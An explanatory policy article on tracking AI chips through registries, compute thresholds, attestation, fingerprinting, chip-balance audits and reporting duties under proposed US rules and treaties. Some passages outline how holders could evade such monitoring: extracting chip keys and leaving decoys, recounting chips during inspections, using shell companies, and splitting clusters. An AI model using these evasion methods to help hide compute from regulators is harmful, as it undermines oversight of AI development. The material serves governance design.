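# Monitoring AI computing hardware: inventories, reporting duties, detection and sanctions

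## What a regulator of AI computing needs to know

Monitoring AI computing hardware means keeping track of how many specialised processors exist for building and running large AI models, who has them and where they are. Governments have begun to tie AI rules to computing power, and they cannot enforce such rules without knowing how much computing power a company or country holds. The work is more like customs control or nuclear safeguards than software regulation, because it relies mainly on serial numbers, declarations, inspections and penalties, with some help from security features inside the chips.

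### AI chips and the case for counting them

An AI chip is a processor built for training large AI models (the stage in which a model learns from data) or running them afterwards. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that most of the arithmetic in AI can be done in parallel, and an AI chip can carry out far more operations at once than an ordinary processor.

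Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips connected by fast networking. Developers usually put them in one building because sending data between distant sites slows the work down. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 20,000-chip H100 cluster that Amazon had announced. A server with eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's servers need more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. That cluster would now be small compared with the largest single site, which had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and of 300,000 by June 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware.

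Sastry and colleagues also give the standard argument for regulating AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so a government can do little to stop people copying them once they leak. A chip, by contrast, is in one place at a time, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Engineers can measure its speed, and a large collection of chips needs a building, a grid connection and cooling equipment that outsiders can often see. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal what its machines are computing.

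A small number of companies make advanced AI chips and the machines and parts they require. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only producer of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90% of advanced chip fabrication. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC also joins the processor and memory into one package.

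Tracking the memory and packaging used in AI chips is a better way to count those chips than tracking processor production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of both components in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that phones and personal computers also need advanced processors, while the memory and packaging go almost entirely into AI. The method has a gap, because no Western regulator can demand production records from Huawei, which designs AI chips in China.

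Ownership is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A regulator could therefore cover most of the stock with five inventories, but the other 29% would be harder to track.

### FLOP, H100-equivalents and thresholds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second. To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

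Getting from chips to a training total takes one more formula:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, estimates the models' computation from chip-hours and chip speed to show where they stand under the EU AI Act. The larger model took about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's B200, for which the report gives a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, the total would be 88,000 × 3,600 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵, or 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate falls to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP with realistic utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach.

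A regulator can get the number of chips and their peak speed from an inventory, but needs the operator's logs to find out how many hours the chips ran and at what utilisation. Utilisation in *Thomson* reached 85% in one stage of training, whereas a cautious estimator might assume 30%. To pass 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 B200s would need 17 days at 30% utilisation and 6 days at 85%. Hardware records therefore give only an upper limit on the computation an owner could have used for training in a given time.

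A compute threshold is the amount of computing, or the size of a cluster, above which a duty or prohibition applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer. US Executive Order 14110 required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast networking, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Some proposed treaties set far lower thresholds, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists. A 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters from 16 H100s, which is two servers, and a plan by Miotti and colleagues would license hardware from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 44 B200s. The revoked US threshold for clusters corresponds to about 44,000 B200s. A regulator using that threshold deals with a handful of well-known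 firms, whereas a two-server threshold would also cover universities, hospitals and small businesses.

Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a developer can stay below a training threshold by training a model less and using more computing when it runs, for instance by having it try a problem many times. A capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then need only 10²⁴. Thresholds on hardware are less vulnerable to this, because a chip adds the same computing capacity to a cluster whatever it is used for.

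### What attestation leaves open

Hardware attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how it works on the H100. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and on request it issues a signed report that a verifier can match to that one chip. A thief cannot produce the report by copying a serial number onto another device. However, a chip can issue a report only once it is installed, powered and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that remote checks of this kind reveal little about chips in shipping or in a warehouse, where they are convenient to divert. Because the verifier has to send each chip a request, attestation provides evidence only about chips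 that the regulator already knows about and that respond.

Four questions remain:

- **Which chips exist?** Makers mostly do not publish exact sales, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges. The estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, more than 15 million H100-equivalents sold or delivered worldwide, draws on earnings reports, analysts and the press.
- **Who holds them?** Owner and user are often different firms. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI, and get it mainly from cloud companies.
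- **What does silence mean?** A chip in a crate, a broken chip and a smuggled chip all produce the same absence of a signal.
- **What is hidden?** Of 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report, researchers could trace 15.7 million to a named company. They expect that more work would trace much of the rest, and put the number left unaccounted for at roughly a million.

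### Completeness and correctness

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it covers everything the owner had to declare. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and declares 8,000 of them, each with the right serial number and address. An inspector could visit every rack on the list and find no error, even though 2,000 chips are undeclared.

The early safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s the agency failed to detect a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq. Afterwards, as Avellar and Grunewald recount, it began to assess each state as a whole, using a much wider range of information.

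Testing correctness and testing completeness require different evidence. To test correctness, an inspector needs a list of what should be on site, though Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an inspector without one may still notice that a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds. To test completeness, the regulator needs a total that does not come from the people making the declarations. The narrow supply chain is useful because it can provide that total. Factory output, minus unsold stock and scrapped chips, should equal the total that owners declare. A shortfall in the declarations shows that chips are missing, but not where they went.

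Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* states that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight.

How complete a regulator's knowledge of computing clusters must be depends on the rule. A regulator can enforce a ban on very large training runs even if a few small clusters go undeclared. Screening what people do with AI models requires more complete knowledge, because running a model takes relatively few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that such screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

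### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, divide a regulator's job into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

If every new chip is recorded as it leaves the factory, the only hidden chips will be those already hidden when the registry began. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, chips made since the registry began would make up about 60% of all capacity after one year and more than 80% after two, so even a regulator that started late would catch up quickly. The older chips would still work, however, and if the threshold for dangerous computing were low, they would remain dangerous for as long as they ran.

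Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements and found that keeping monitored chips within the rules had received the most attention. They list 15 kinds of measure for that task, 11 for bringing new chips under monitoring and 8 for finding hidden chips. Two of the proposals have no measures for finding hidden chips. These counts are only a rough guide, because the grouping is their own and one good satellite programme may be worth several lesser measures. Still, the neglect of hidden chips matters because they judge that finding them is the task that fails first as thresholds drop, with satellites becoming unreliable somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents. They don't recommend that researchers all move to this problem, since progress on it may be harder. They assess only technical feasibility, and don't cover law, cost or what should happen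 after someone finds a violation.

### Different rules need different data

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, needs to know whether each chip it licensed is still in the approved country, with the approved customer and in the approved use. BIS has data from licences and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald observe that these show cumulative shipments, not which chips are on site today. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, would require location checks for exported chips.

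Domestic AI law mostly regulates developers. To apply the EU threshold, a regulator needs to know how much computing went into training a model and who trained it. Developers often rent the machines, so a cloud provider's billing records, which show chip-hours by customer, may be more useful than a list of serial numbers. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A regulator can enforce such duties with little knowledge of where the chips are.

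An international agreement would require the most information. Each government would want assurance that the other had declared all its computing hardware, including any it would rather not show. The parties would also have the strongest reasons to withhold this information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location and capacity could reveal strategic secrets.

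### How the parts depend on one another

Suppose a cloud company abroad buys 2,000 chips, and the regulator's registry lists them because the maker had to report the sale. Eight months later, 300 of them stop responding to attestation requests. Unless the company has a duty to report transfers and failures, the regulator cannot tell whether those chips were resold or lost power. With that duty, the company must give an explanation that an inspector can check. If it reports that it sold the chips, for example, the buyer should have its own report on file, and the chips should be at the buyer's address.

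Suppose a company says it sold 300 chips to a buyer that turns out not to exist. The regulator can start its search with the chips' serial numbers, a last known location and a date, which is far better than scanning the world for suspicious buildings. If the search still fails, the regulator can penalize the company for its false account. That penalty has to exceed what the chips fetch on the black market, and the penalty for not reporting has to be at least as high, or the next company will report nothing. To impose either penalty, the regulator has to use the registry to prove who held the chips and when.

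## Building and keeping a registry of AI chips

A registry is reliable evidence of ownership only if it tracks every chip from manufacture to disposal. Ansari compares such a record to the accounts that nuclear regulators keep of uranium and plutonium. The first steps are to decide which chips to record and to give each one an identifier that lasts through years of resale. Chips already in use when the registry opened are harder to register because nobody enrolled them at the factory.

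### Which chips to register

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking AI chips rather than data centres, although data centres are far fewer and might seem easier to list first. Roughly 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. AI chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, so a 10-megawatt data centre could hold ten times as much computing after five years. A list of large data centres would therefore miss more computing every year.

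Defining an AI chip is also difficult, because many processors can run AI models to some extent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other processors. Their draft treaty sets its limit by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing another chip's score by 15,824 gives its performance in H100-equivalents.

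The draft covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are at the limit and stay exempt, but a third server brings all 24 chips under the rules. Chips in different buildings count together if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them or if they work on the same job. The draft also forbids owners from splitting up or rotating chips to stay below the limit.

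The 16-chip limit is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule affects almost no individuals. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins under the draft, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where prohibition begins. Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find, but say the limit may have to drop to 8.

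Any fixed limit also weakens over time. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year, so after two years 16 chips could do what once took 144. To slow this, they propose also restricting research on AI algorithms, a much more intrusive policy than a registry.

### Giving each chip a lasting identity

The simplest identifier is the manufacturer's serial number. It works for old chips and needs no new technology. It is good for catching careless bookkeeping but poor at catching fraud, because a dishonest owner can put a false label on a different card.

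A secret key inside the chip, like those used in hardware attestation, is harder but not impossible to copy. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its security system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Such a person might extract the key with an ion beam or a laser microscope. The owner could then ship the chip abroad and leave a decoy to respond in its place.

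Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes a chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the program records it as a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which threads race and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before sale, the registrar would record the chip's fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a server would send the chip an unused seed and compare the resulting fingerprint with the record, so an owner could not reuse saved fingerprints from earlier checks.

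Researchers tested the fingerprinting method on 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider, with two seeds and ten runs for each. One run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. These are good results for a first attempt, but at a 1.2% error rate, an inspection of 10,000 chips would misidentify about 120, and telling millions of chips apart is harder than telling 24 apart. The experiment also did not establish that a fingerprint stays the same after transport, restarts or a change of temperature. A registry needs fingerprints to remain stable because every chip is transported after the factory enrols it.

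Enrolling each chip would also take about 100 minutes of testing before sale. This assumes one check a week for five years, which uses up 260 seeds, with eight recorded runs per seed, as in the experiment, and 2.9 seconds per run.

A dishonest testing plant could also corrupt the registry at enrolment by reading a new chip's identifier and registering a counterfeit under it. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes a defence. When the chip first powers on, inside a secure module, it computes an identifier from the fingerprints of several of its components and sends it, encrypted, to a ledger. The ledger accepts only one registration for each chip.

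A factory might also make some chips without recording them. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips", after home-made guns without serial numbers. They think factories are unlikely to do this, and suggest that regulators could detect it with instruments on the production machines or by looking for undeclared purchases of materials.

### What an entry holds and how it changes

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry of each chip's serial number, location, ownership history, declared use and transfers. Scher and colleagues would also include the chip's type and its network connections, which determine whether separate machines form one cluster.

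An entry also needs separate fields for owner, operator and user, which are often different firms. Epoch AI notes that a data-centre builder or outside investors may own part of the hardware. If the only field were "owner", companies would fill it in inconsistently.

The location field helps regulators interpret data from other sources. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to location checks partly because BIS might not be able to interpret the results without more context. A registry would provide some of that context. For example, a signal from Johor, Malaysia, would be suspicious for a chip registered in Texas unless the owner had reported moving it to Johor.

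Each event in a chip's life should change its entry in a particular way:

| Event | Change to the entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | New owner; the old one stays in the history | Matching reports from seller and buyer |
| Move | New site, same owner | Notice before departure and receipt on arrival |
| Repair | The repairer becomes the temporary holder | Repair order and identity check on return |
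| Theft or loss | Status becomes "missing"; the entry stays open | Owner's report and an investigation |
| Scrapping | The entry closes | Certificate of destruction |

Repairs can easily introduce errors into the registry. If a manufacturer replaces a faulty card, the owner still has the same number of chips, but one serial number is different. If the owner records only "repaired", the registry will still list the returned chip and omit its replacement.

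A registry has to keep a record of lost chips, or holders could divert chips and claim they were stolen. Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the last holder should be responsible for unfinished chips that disappear on the way from the factory. If an owner reports that many finished chips were lost or damaged beyond recognition, the authorities would investigate whether the owner is lying.

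Scher and colleagues are strictest about scrapping chips. Under their draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials have overseen its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. This is sensible because a repair shop may be able to fix a chip that its owner considers beyond repair.

### Who keeps the registry and who may see it

The cheapest way to build a registry is for one government to start with the chipmakers. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), from the AI policy research group Convergence Analysis, found that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could therefore register new chips by working with two or three American companies. Google's and Amazon's own chips would need separate treatment, because those companies mostly keep their chips and rent out access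 to them.

Chips are harder to track after their first sale abroad. Convergence Analysis knew of no precedent for the United States enforcing a requirement to report transfers between two foreign companies. It suggests expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. A company that refused to report could lose access to future chips. The group expects allies to object to such a wide extension of American surveillance.

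A shared registry might lessen that objection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies start with unique identifiers and a registry, then add chain-of-custody rules and random audits. Shavit would have an international consortium of governments keep the registry, because countries that want to check on each other need a list they all trust. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body keeps the registry under a council that initially has two members, the United States and China. Either country may veto the body's decisions, and both continue to gather their own intelligence.

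Some people with a stake in the registry need to see only part of it. Foreign inspectors could check samples of sales records instead of every transaction, as Scher and colleagues suggest. A buyer of used chips needs to know only whether a serial number is genuine, whether the seller is the registered owner and whether anyone has reported the chip stolen.

### Registering chips already sold

The maker can record a new chip's identity before anyone has a reason to hide it, but for older chips the regulator has to start with whoever has them now. An inspector can fingerprint an older chip on a first visit, but without a factory record for comparison, the inspector cannot prove that it is the chip the maker originally sold under that serial number.

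Epoch AI's ownership count is the best public estimate of who owns the existing AI chips. Its researchers divide their estimate of total sales among owners, using what chipmakers and buyers have disclosed. They traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (78%) to individual companies. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

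A registry entry requires much more than an owner's name. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, although that project looked only at large sites. The ownership figures are estimates of quantities and are not based on serial numbers. They also depend on when chipmakers book revenue, which can be when chips reach a server assembler, weeks or months before they are running in a data centre. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so some of the chips it assigns to owners elsewhere may be in China.

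Regulators will find the count most useful for deciding whom to ask first. Among the five companies that hold most of the stock of AI chips, Google would come first, with about a quarter of the world's AI computing power according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring clusters in order of size, starting with the largest. Owners would have to declare their clusters, and officials would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers, server builders and distributors. Governments could also buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites. The goal is to monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100.

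The last group, from 16 to 100, would take up to two years. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's own main text, which gives countries 120 days to locate and register every cluster above the limit. The two-year estimate is more believable because sales records show only who first bought a server. A small company may since have sold it, closed down or moved, and three servers fit in an ordinary room.

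A regulator could avoid all this by registering only new chips. Scher and colleagues reject that option, arguing that the old chips would stay dangerous however small their share of the total became. This argument is strong for a treaty meant to stop every large training run. But an incomplete registry would still be worth having for export controls, which aim to slow a rival down.

### The chip balance

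Once an owner's chips are in the registry, an inspector can test the records with simple arithmetic:

expected chips = opening stock + chips received − chips transferred − chips retired

Suppose an owner starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, transfers 500 to other companies and retires 300. There should be 10,000 + 2,000 − 500 − 300 = 11,200 chips. Inspectors count 11,150, so 50 are missing.

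Inspectors can count AI chips individually, whereas nuclear inspectors weigh and sample material, and a small difference from the records may come from their instruments. If a chip count doesn't match the records, a second count will correct any miscount, and any gap that remains is either an error in the records or a missing chip.

A shortfall in the count can have many innocent explanations. The supplier may have invoiced 2,000 chips and delivered 1,950. The owner may have transferred 550 and reported 500, or thrown away 50 broken chips without a certificate. Some may be at a repair shop, or on a truck that left the day before the count. If none of these explanations holds, someone has stolen or diverted the chips.

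The serial numbers help tell these cases apart. If all 50 come from the same delivery and nobody installed them, a short shipment is likely. If they appear in another company's inventory, the owner failed to report a transfer. If they answered attestation requests from the owner's racks until March and then stopped, the inspector should ask who had access to the building that month.

Inspectors have to compare serial numbers as well as totals, because some problems cancel out in a count. A shortfall of 50 could be 80 missing chips and 30 undeclared ones. If an owner sold 50 H100s and put cheaper cards in their slots, the count would still match the expected 11,200.

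Owners could also try to manipulate the count during an inspection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that staff could move undeclared chips into areas that inspectors will not revisit. To hide a shortage, they could carry chips that have already been counted ahead of the inspectors to be counted again. Recording each serial number would expose the double counting. Baker also suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum time after receiving them, so that owners cannot always claim that the chips inspectors want to see have just left.

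A regulator should ask for an explanation of each missing chip and not accept a percentage as normal loss. Fifty chips are only 0.45% of this owner's stock, but they would be worth about $1.6 million at the 2025 price and are three times the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Under the assumptions that Scher and colleagues used for 16 chips, 50 H100s could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in 234 days. If every owner had a gap of 0.45%, about 90,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips would be missing.

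The accounts must also balance across owners. The 500 chips that this owner transferred must appear as 500 chips received elsewhere. When the regulator adds up all the accounts, the transfers cancel out, leaving one total to compare with factory output.

### Four proposals compared

The proposals differ mainly in how much of the chip stock they cover. The lightest is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposes that BIS be notified whenever a large batch of controlled chips changes owner or location abroad.

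| Proposal | Chips covered | When the record changes | Keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Advanced chips from the factory on; individual buyers may be exempt | On resale or damage | International consortium |
| Convergence Analysis | High-end chips, from manufacture | On each transfer | BIS |
| CNAS | Batches of more than 100 controlled items with a foreign party or place | Within a month of the transaction | BIS |
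| Scher and colleagues | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, old and new | 14 days before a transfer; full update every 90 days | Treaty body |

CNAS's version could start soonest, since the think tank believes BIS could run it with its present powers and budget. But it would record only movements. A chip sold before the rule took effect would not appear until it moved again in a large enough batch, and chips that stay in the United States under American ownership would never appear. The threshold is also high enough that, if each item were an eight-chip server, a seller could ship 800 chips without a notice. CNAS assumes in its own model of smuggling that some vendors sell as few as 17 chips a month, so the rule would miss some smuggling.

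Convergence Analysis would record chips when they are made, which gives the regulator a total to compare later reports against. It is more pessimistic than CNAS about reaching foreign resellers. It thinks worldwide reporting needs a drastic expansion of American law, while CNAS treats the reporting duty as a modest addition to export rules that already bind companies abroad. Both proposals rely on the threat of cutting off chip supplies to companies that do not report. That threat works on a cloud company that needs next year's chips, but it has little effect on a shell company set up for one shipment.

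Shavit's directory is instead meant to let inspectors pick chips at random and check what they have been computing. A random sample is only fair if the directory is complete. The same sampling would also show whether the directory is accurate.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would go well beyond record-keeping by gathering the chips into monitored sites, because they believe inspectors currently need physical access to confirm what a chip is doing. Large data centres could stay where they are, while clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. Fewer sites would make the chip balance much easier to check, but a government that only wants to enforce export licences does not need to move the chips.

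### What governments record now

The cluster reports required by the revoked Executive Order 14110 gave the United States part of a registry. According to Sastry and colleagues, the reports covered each large cluster's location and total computing power. They did not track individual chips from one owner to the next.

More recent American proposals concentrate on exports. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August 2025 would require covered chips to have a location-verification mechanism before export and impose a notification duty on licence holders. It would not cover chips that never leave the United States. Autumn Dorsey, a former Heritage Foundation analyst, argued for such checks in May 2026. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) wrote of the most advanced chips that "we have no idea where they go". This exaggerates how little is publicly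 known, given how many chips Epoch AI has traced to their owners.

A government might also keep a registry without publishing it, and it is especially hard to tell from outside whether China does. Epoch AI infers Chinese holdings from sales of Huawei's chips and of American chips designed to comply with export rules, but sales data cannot show whether the Chinese government keeps a registry.

### Objections

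A registry threatens privacy more when it covers smaller owners. Sastry and colleagues consider what corrupt or oppressive officials could do with the records, but argue that governments already track many transactions, such as cash payments above $10,000 to American businesses, and that a registry could exclude the kinds and quantities of chips that individuals buy. This is a good answer today because very few people own more than 16 H100s. It would no longer be adequate if better algorithms made ordinary computers dangerous, and Scher and colleagues themselves call monitoring consumer machines morally undesirable.

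Companies have more to lose from disclosure than individuals do. A rival who knew how many chips a developer was installing, and where, could guess the size and timing of its next model. Much of this information is already public in rough form, such as Epoch AI's estimates for Google, but delivery dates, exact sites and network layouts mostly are not. A regulator can limit the exposure by showing outside inspectors only samples, but it must hold the full records itself to calculate the balance.

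CNAS expects reporting to be only a minor burden for sellers, because large ones probably track their sales already and small ones have few enough to report by hand, but it doesn't estimate the cost. Convergence Analysis is more worried about the regulator, BIS, which it describes as severely underfunded. CNAS says BIS could collect the notices within its existing budget, but it also asks Congress to raise that budget from $191 million to $313 million. Most of the money would go toward finding out which notices are false.

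The most serious objection is that the database itself could leak. Sastry and colleagues warn that government files on companies' use of computing would attract commercial and foreign spies, and that officials who leave for a competitor could take valuable knowledge with them. A chip registry contains less about what companies are developing, but it also lists the addresses of chips worth about $30,000 each. Storing addresses separately from owners' names and logging every search would reduce the damage from a single break-in, but would do less against an insider with access to both sets of records. Small owners would bear most of the added risk of theft, because giant data centres are already easy to find, whereas a thief would otherwise have no way of knowing that a university keeps three servers in its basement.

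## Who must report what, and when

A registry goes out of date unless somebody tells the regulator about each sale, move and loss. No single company tracks a chip from the factory to its last user, so the regulator has to collect reports from several companies and compare them. As of December 2026, few laws require such reports. Existing reporting duties mostly concern AI models, electricity use or exports, and reveal chips only indirectly.

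### What each company knows

A chip maker such as TSMC and the packager that adds the memory know how many units they made for each chip designer, but not where the finished products go. The designer, such as Nvidia, knows the serial numbers and the first buyer. A server maker then installs the chips and ships the machines to a distributor or directly to an owner.

| Company | What it can report | Whose records should match |
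|---|---|---|
| Chip maker and packager | Units produced for each designer | The designer; memory suppliers |
| Designer | Serial numbers, first buyer, warranty returns | Server makers |
| Server maker | Which chips are in which server, and where it went | Distributors and owners |
| Distributor | Final buyer and delivery address | The owner; customs |
| Owner | Site, installation date, transfers, losses | The seller; the next buyer |
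| Cloud provider | Customers and their chip-hours | The model developer |
| Model developer | Purpose of a training run and its total FLOP | The cloud provider |

If a server maker reports shipping 4,000 chips to a distributor in Singapore and the distributor reports receiving 3,200, one of the reports is wrong, and the regulator knows which two companies to question. The comparison fails if both companies lie or if the buyer is a shell company. Distributors therefore deserve particular attention, since a distributor may be the only established firm that has dealt with the final buyer.

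American export rules already impose some duties on companies at the start of this chain. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires chip factories and packagers to check the companies whose designs they produce. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that under this rule a factory must presume an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS left designers in certain countries with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The aim is to stop a Chinese company from ordering AI chips through a front company, but the checks do not give BIS a count of every chip produced.

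For chips sold inside the United States, similar duties are still only proposals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed several in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). Chip makers would report large purchases and the buyers' identities. Data centres would report the type and number of their chips, large owners would report resales, and developers would report which hardware they had used for training. BIS could then check a developer's report against the data centre's, and the data centre's against the chip maker's.

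### Four kinds of report

| Report | Trigger | Suitable deadline | What it lets the regulator check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of stock | A calendar date | Each quarter or year | Whether the last statement, adjusted for transfers, gives the new total |
| Transfer notice | A sale or move | Before departure, or within a month after | Whether the other party reports the same chips |
| Event report | Theft, loss or suspected diversion | A few days | Police and insurance records; the chip's last attestation |
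| Notice of a large training run | A plan to pass a compute threshold | Before the run starts | Cloud billing, and whether the site has enough chips |

A statement of stock can expose a mistake that nobody noticed when it happened, but it may do so late. If owners file every 90 days, a chip that disappears the day after one statement will not show up as missing for another 89 days. Transfer notices shorten the delay. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require them 14 days before a transfer, while CNAS would allow a month afterwards. Advance notice gives officials time to inspect or block a shipment, but it is less accurate than later notice because sales fall through and delivery dates change.

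Event reports need the shortest deadline, since a thief can get a server out of the country within days. The proposed Chip Security Act would make licence holders tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that an exported chip was not where it was supposed to be, had reached an unauthorised user or had been tampered with. Any such duty depends on what the company knows, so the absence of a report may mean only that nobody looked. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty by making owners confirm, in each statement of stock, that they counted their chips and found none missing.

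Notices of training runs cover how chips are used rather than where they are. They belong in the same system because a run of a given size needs a minimum number of chips for a minimum time, and those chips should appear in someone's inventory.

### The American proposal of 2024

The most detailed reporting rule the United States has drafted for AI computing never took effect. BIS published it in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 to carry out Executive Order 14110. It would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches.

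Two activities would have triggered a report. One was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. The executive order had set the connection threshold at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data centre. The proposal left out the single-site condition, so several buildings joined by fast links could have counted as one cluster.

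Companies would have emailed notices on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, each covering plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and 7 days to clarify one. For seven quarters after its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm that it had nothing to report. This was sensible, because a missing email during those quarters would have been a breach in itself, whatever the reason.

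Because the quarterly notices would look six months ahead, most plans would appear in two of them. A run planned for September would be in both the April and the July notice, and BIS could ask about any change between them. But a company that decided on a run on 16 April would not have had to report it until 15 July. The Future of Life Institute calculated that a cluster at the threshold speed could complete 10²⁶ operations in 11 days. Even at 40% utilisation, the run would take 29 days, so it could start and finish before BIS heard of it. But BIS would probably have known about the cluster, since its owner would have had to report that too. The institute suggested lowering the cluster threshold to 10¹⁹ operations per second, at which the same run would take at least 116 days.

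The proposal was weaker on hardware than the order behind it, which called for each large cluster's location and total computing power. BIS committed itself to asking about training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safety tests and other risks. The list was a minimum, so BIS could have added questions about location and chip counts, but the draft did not require it to.

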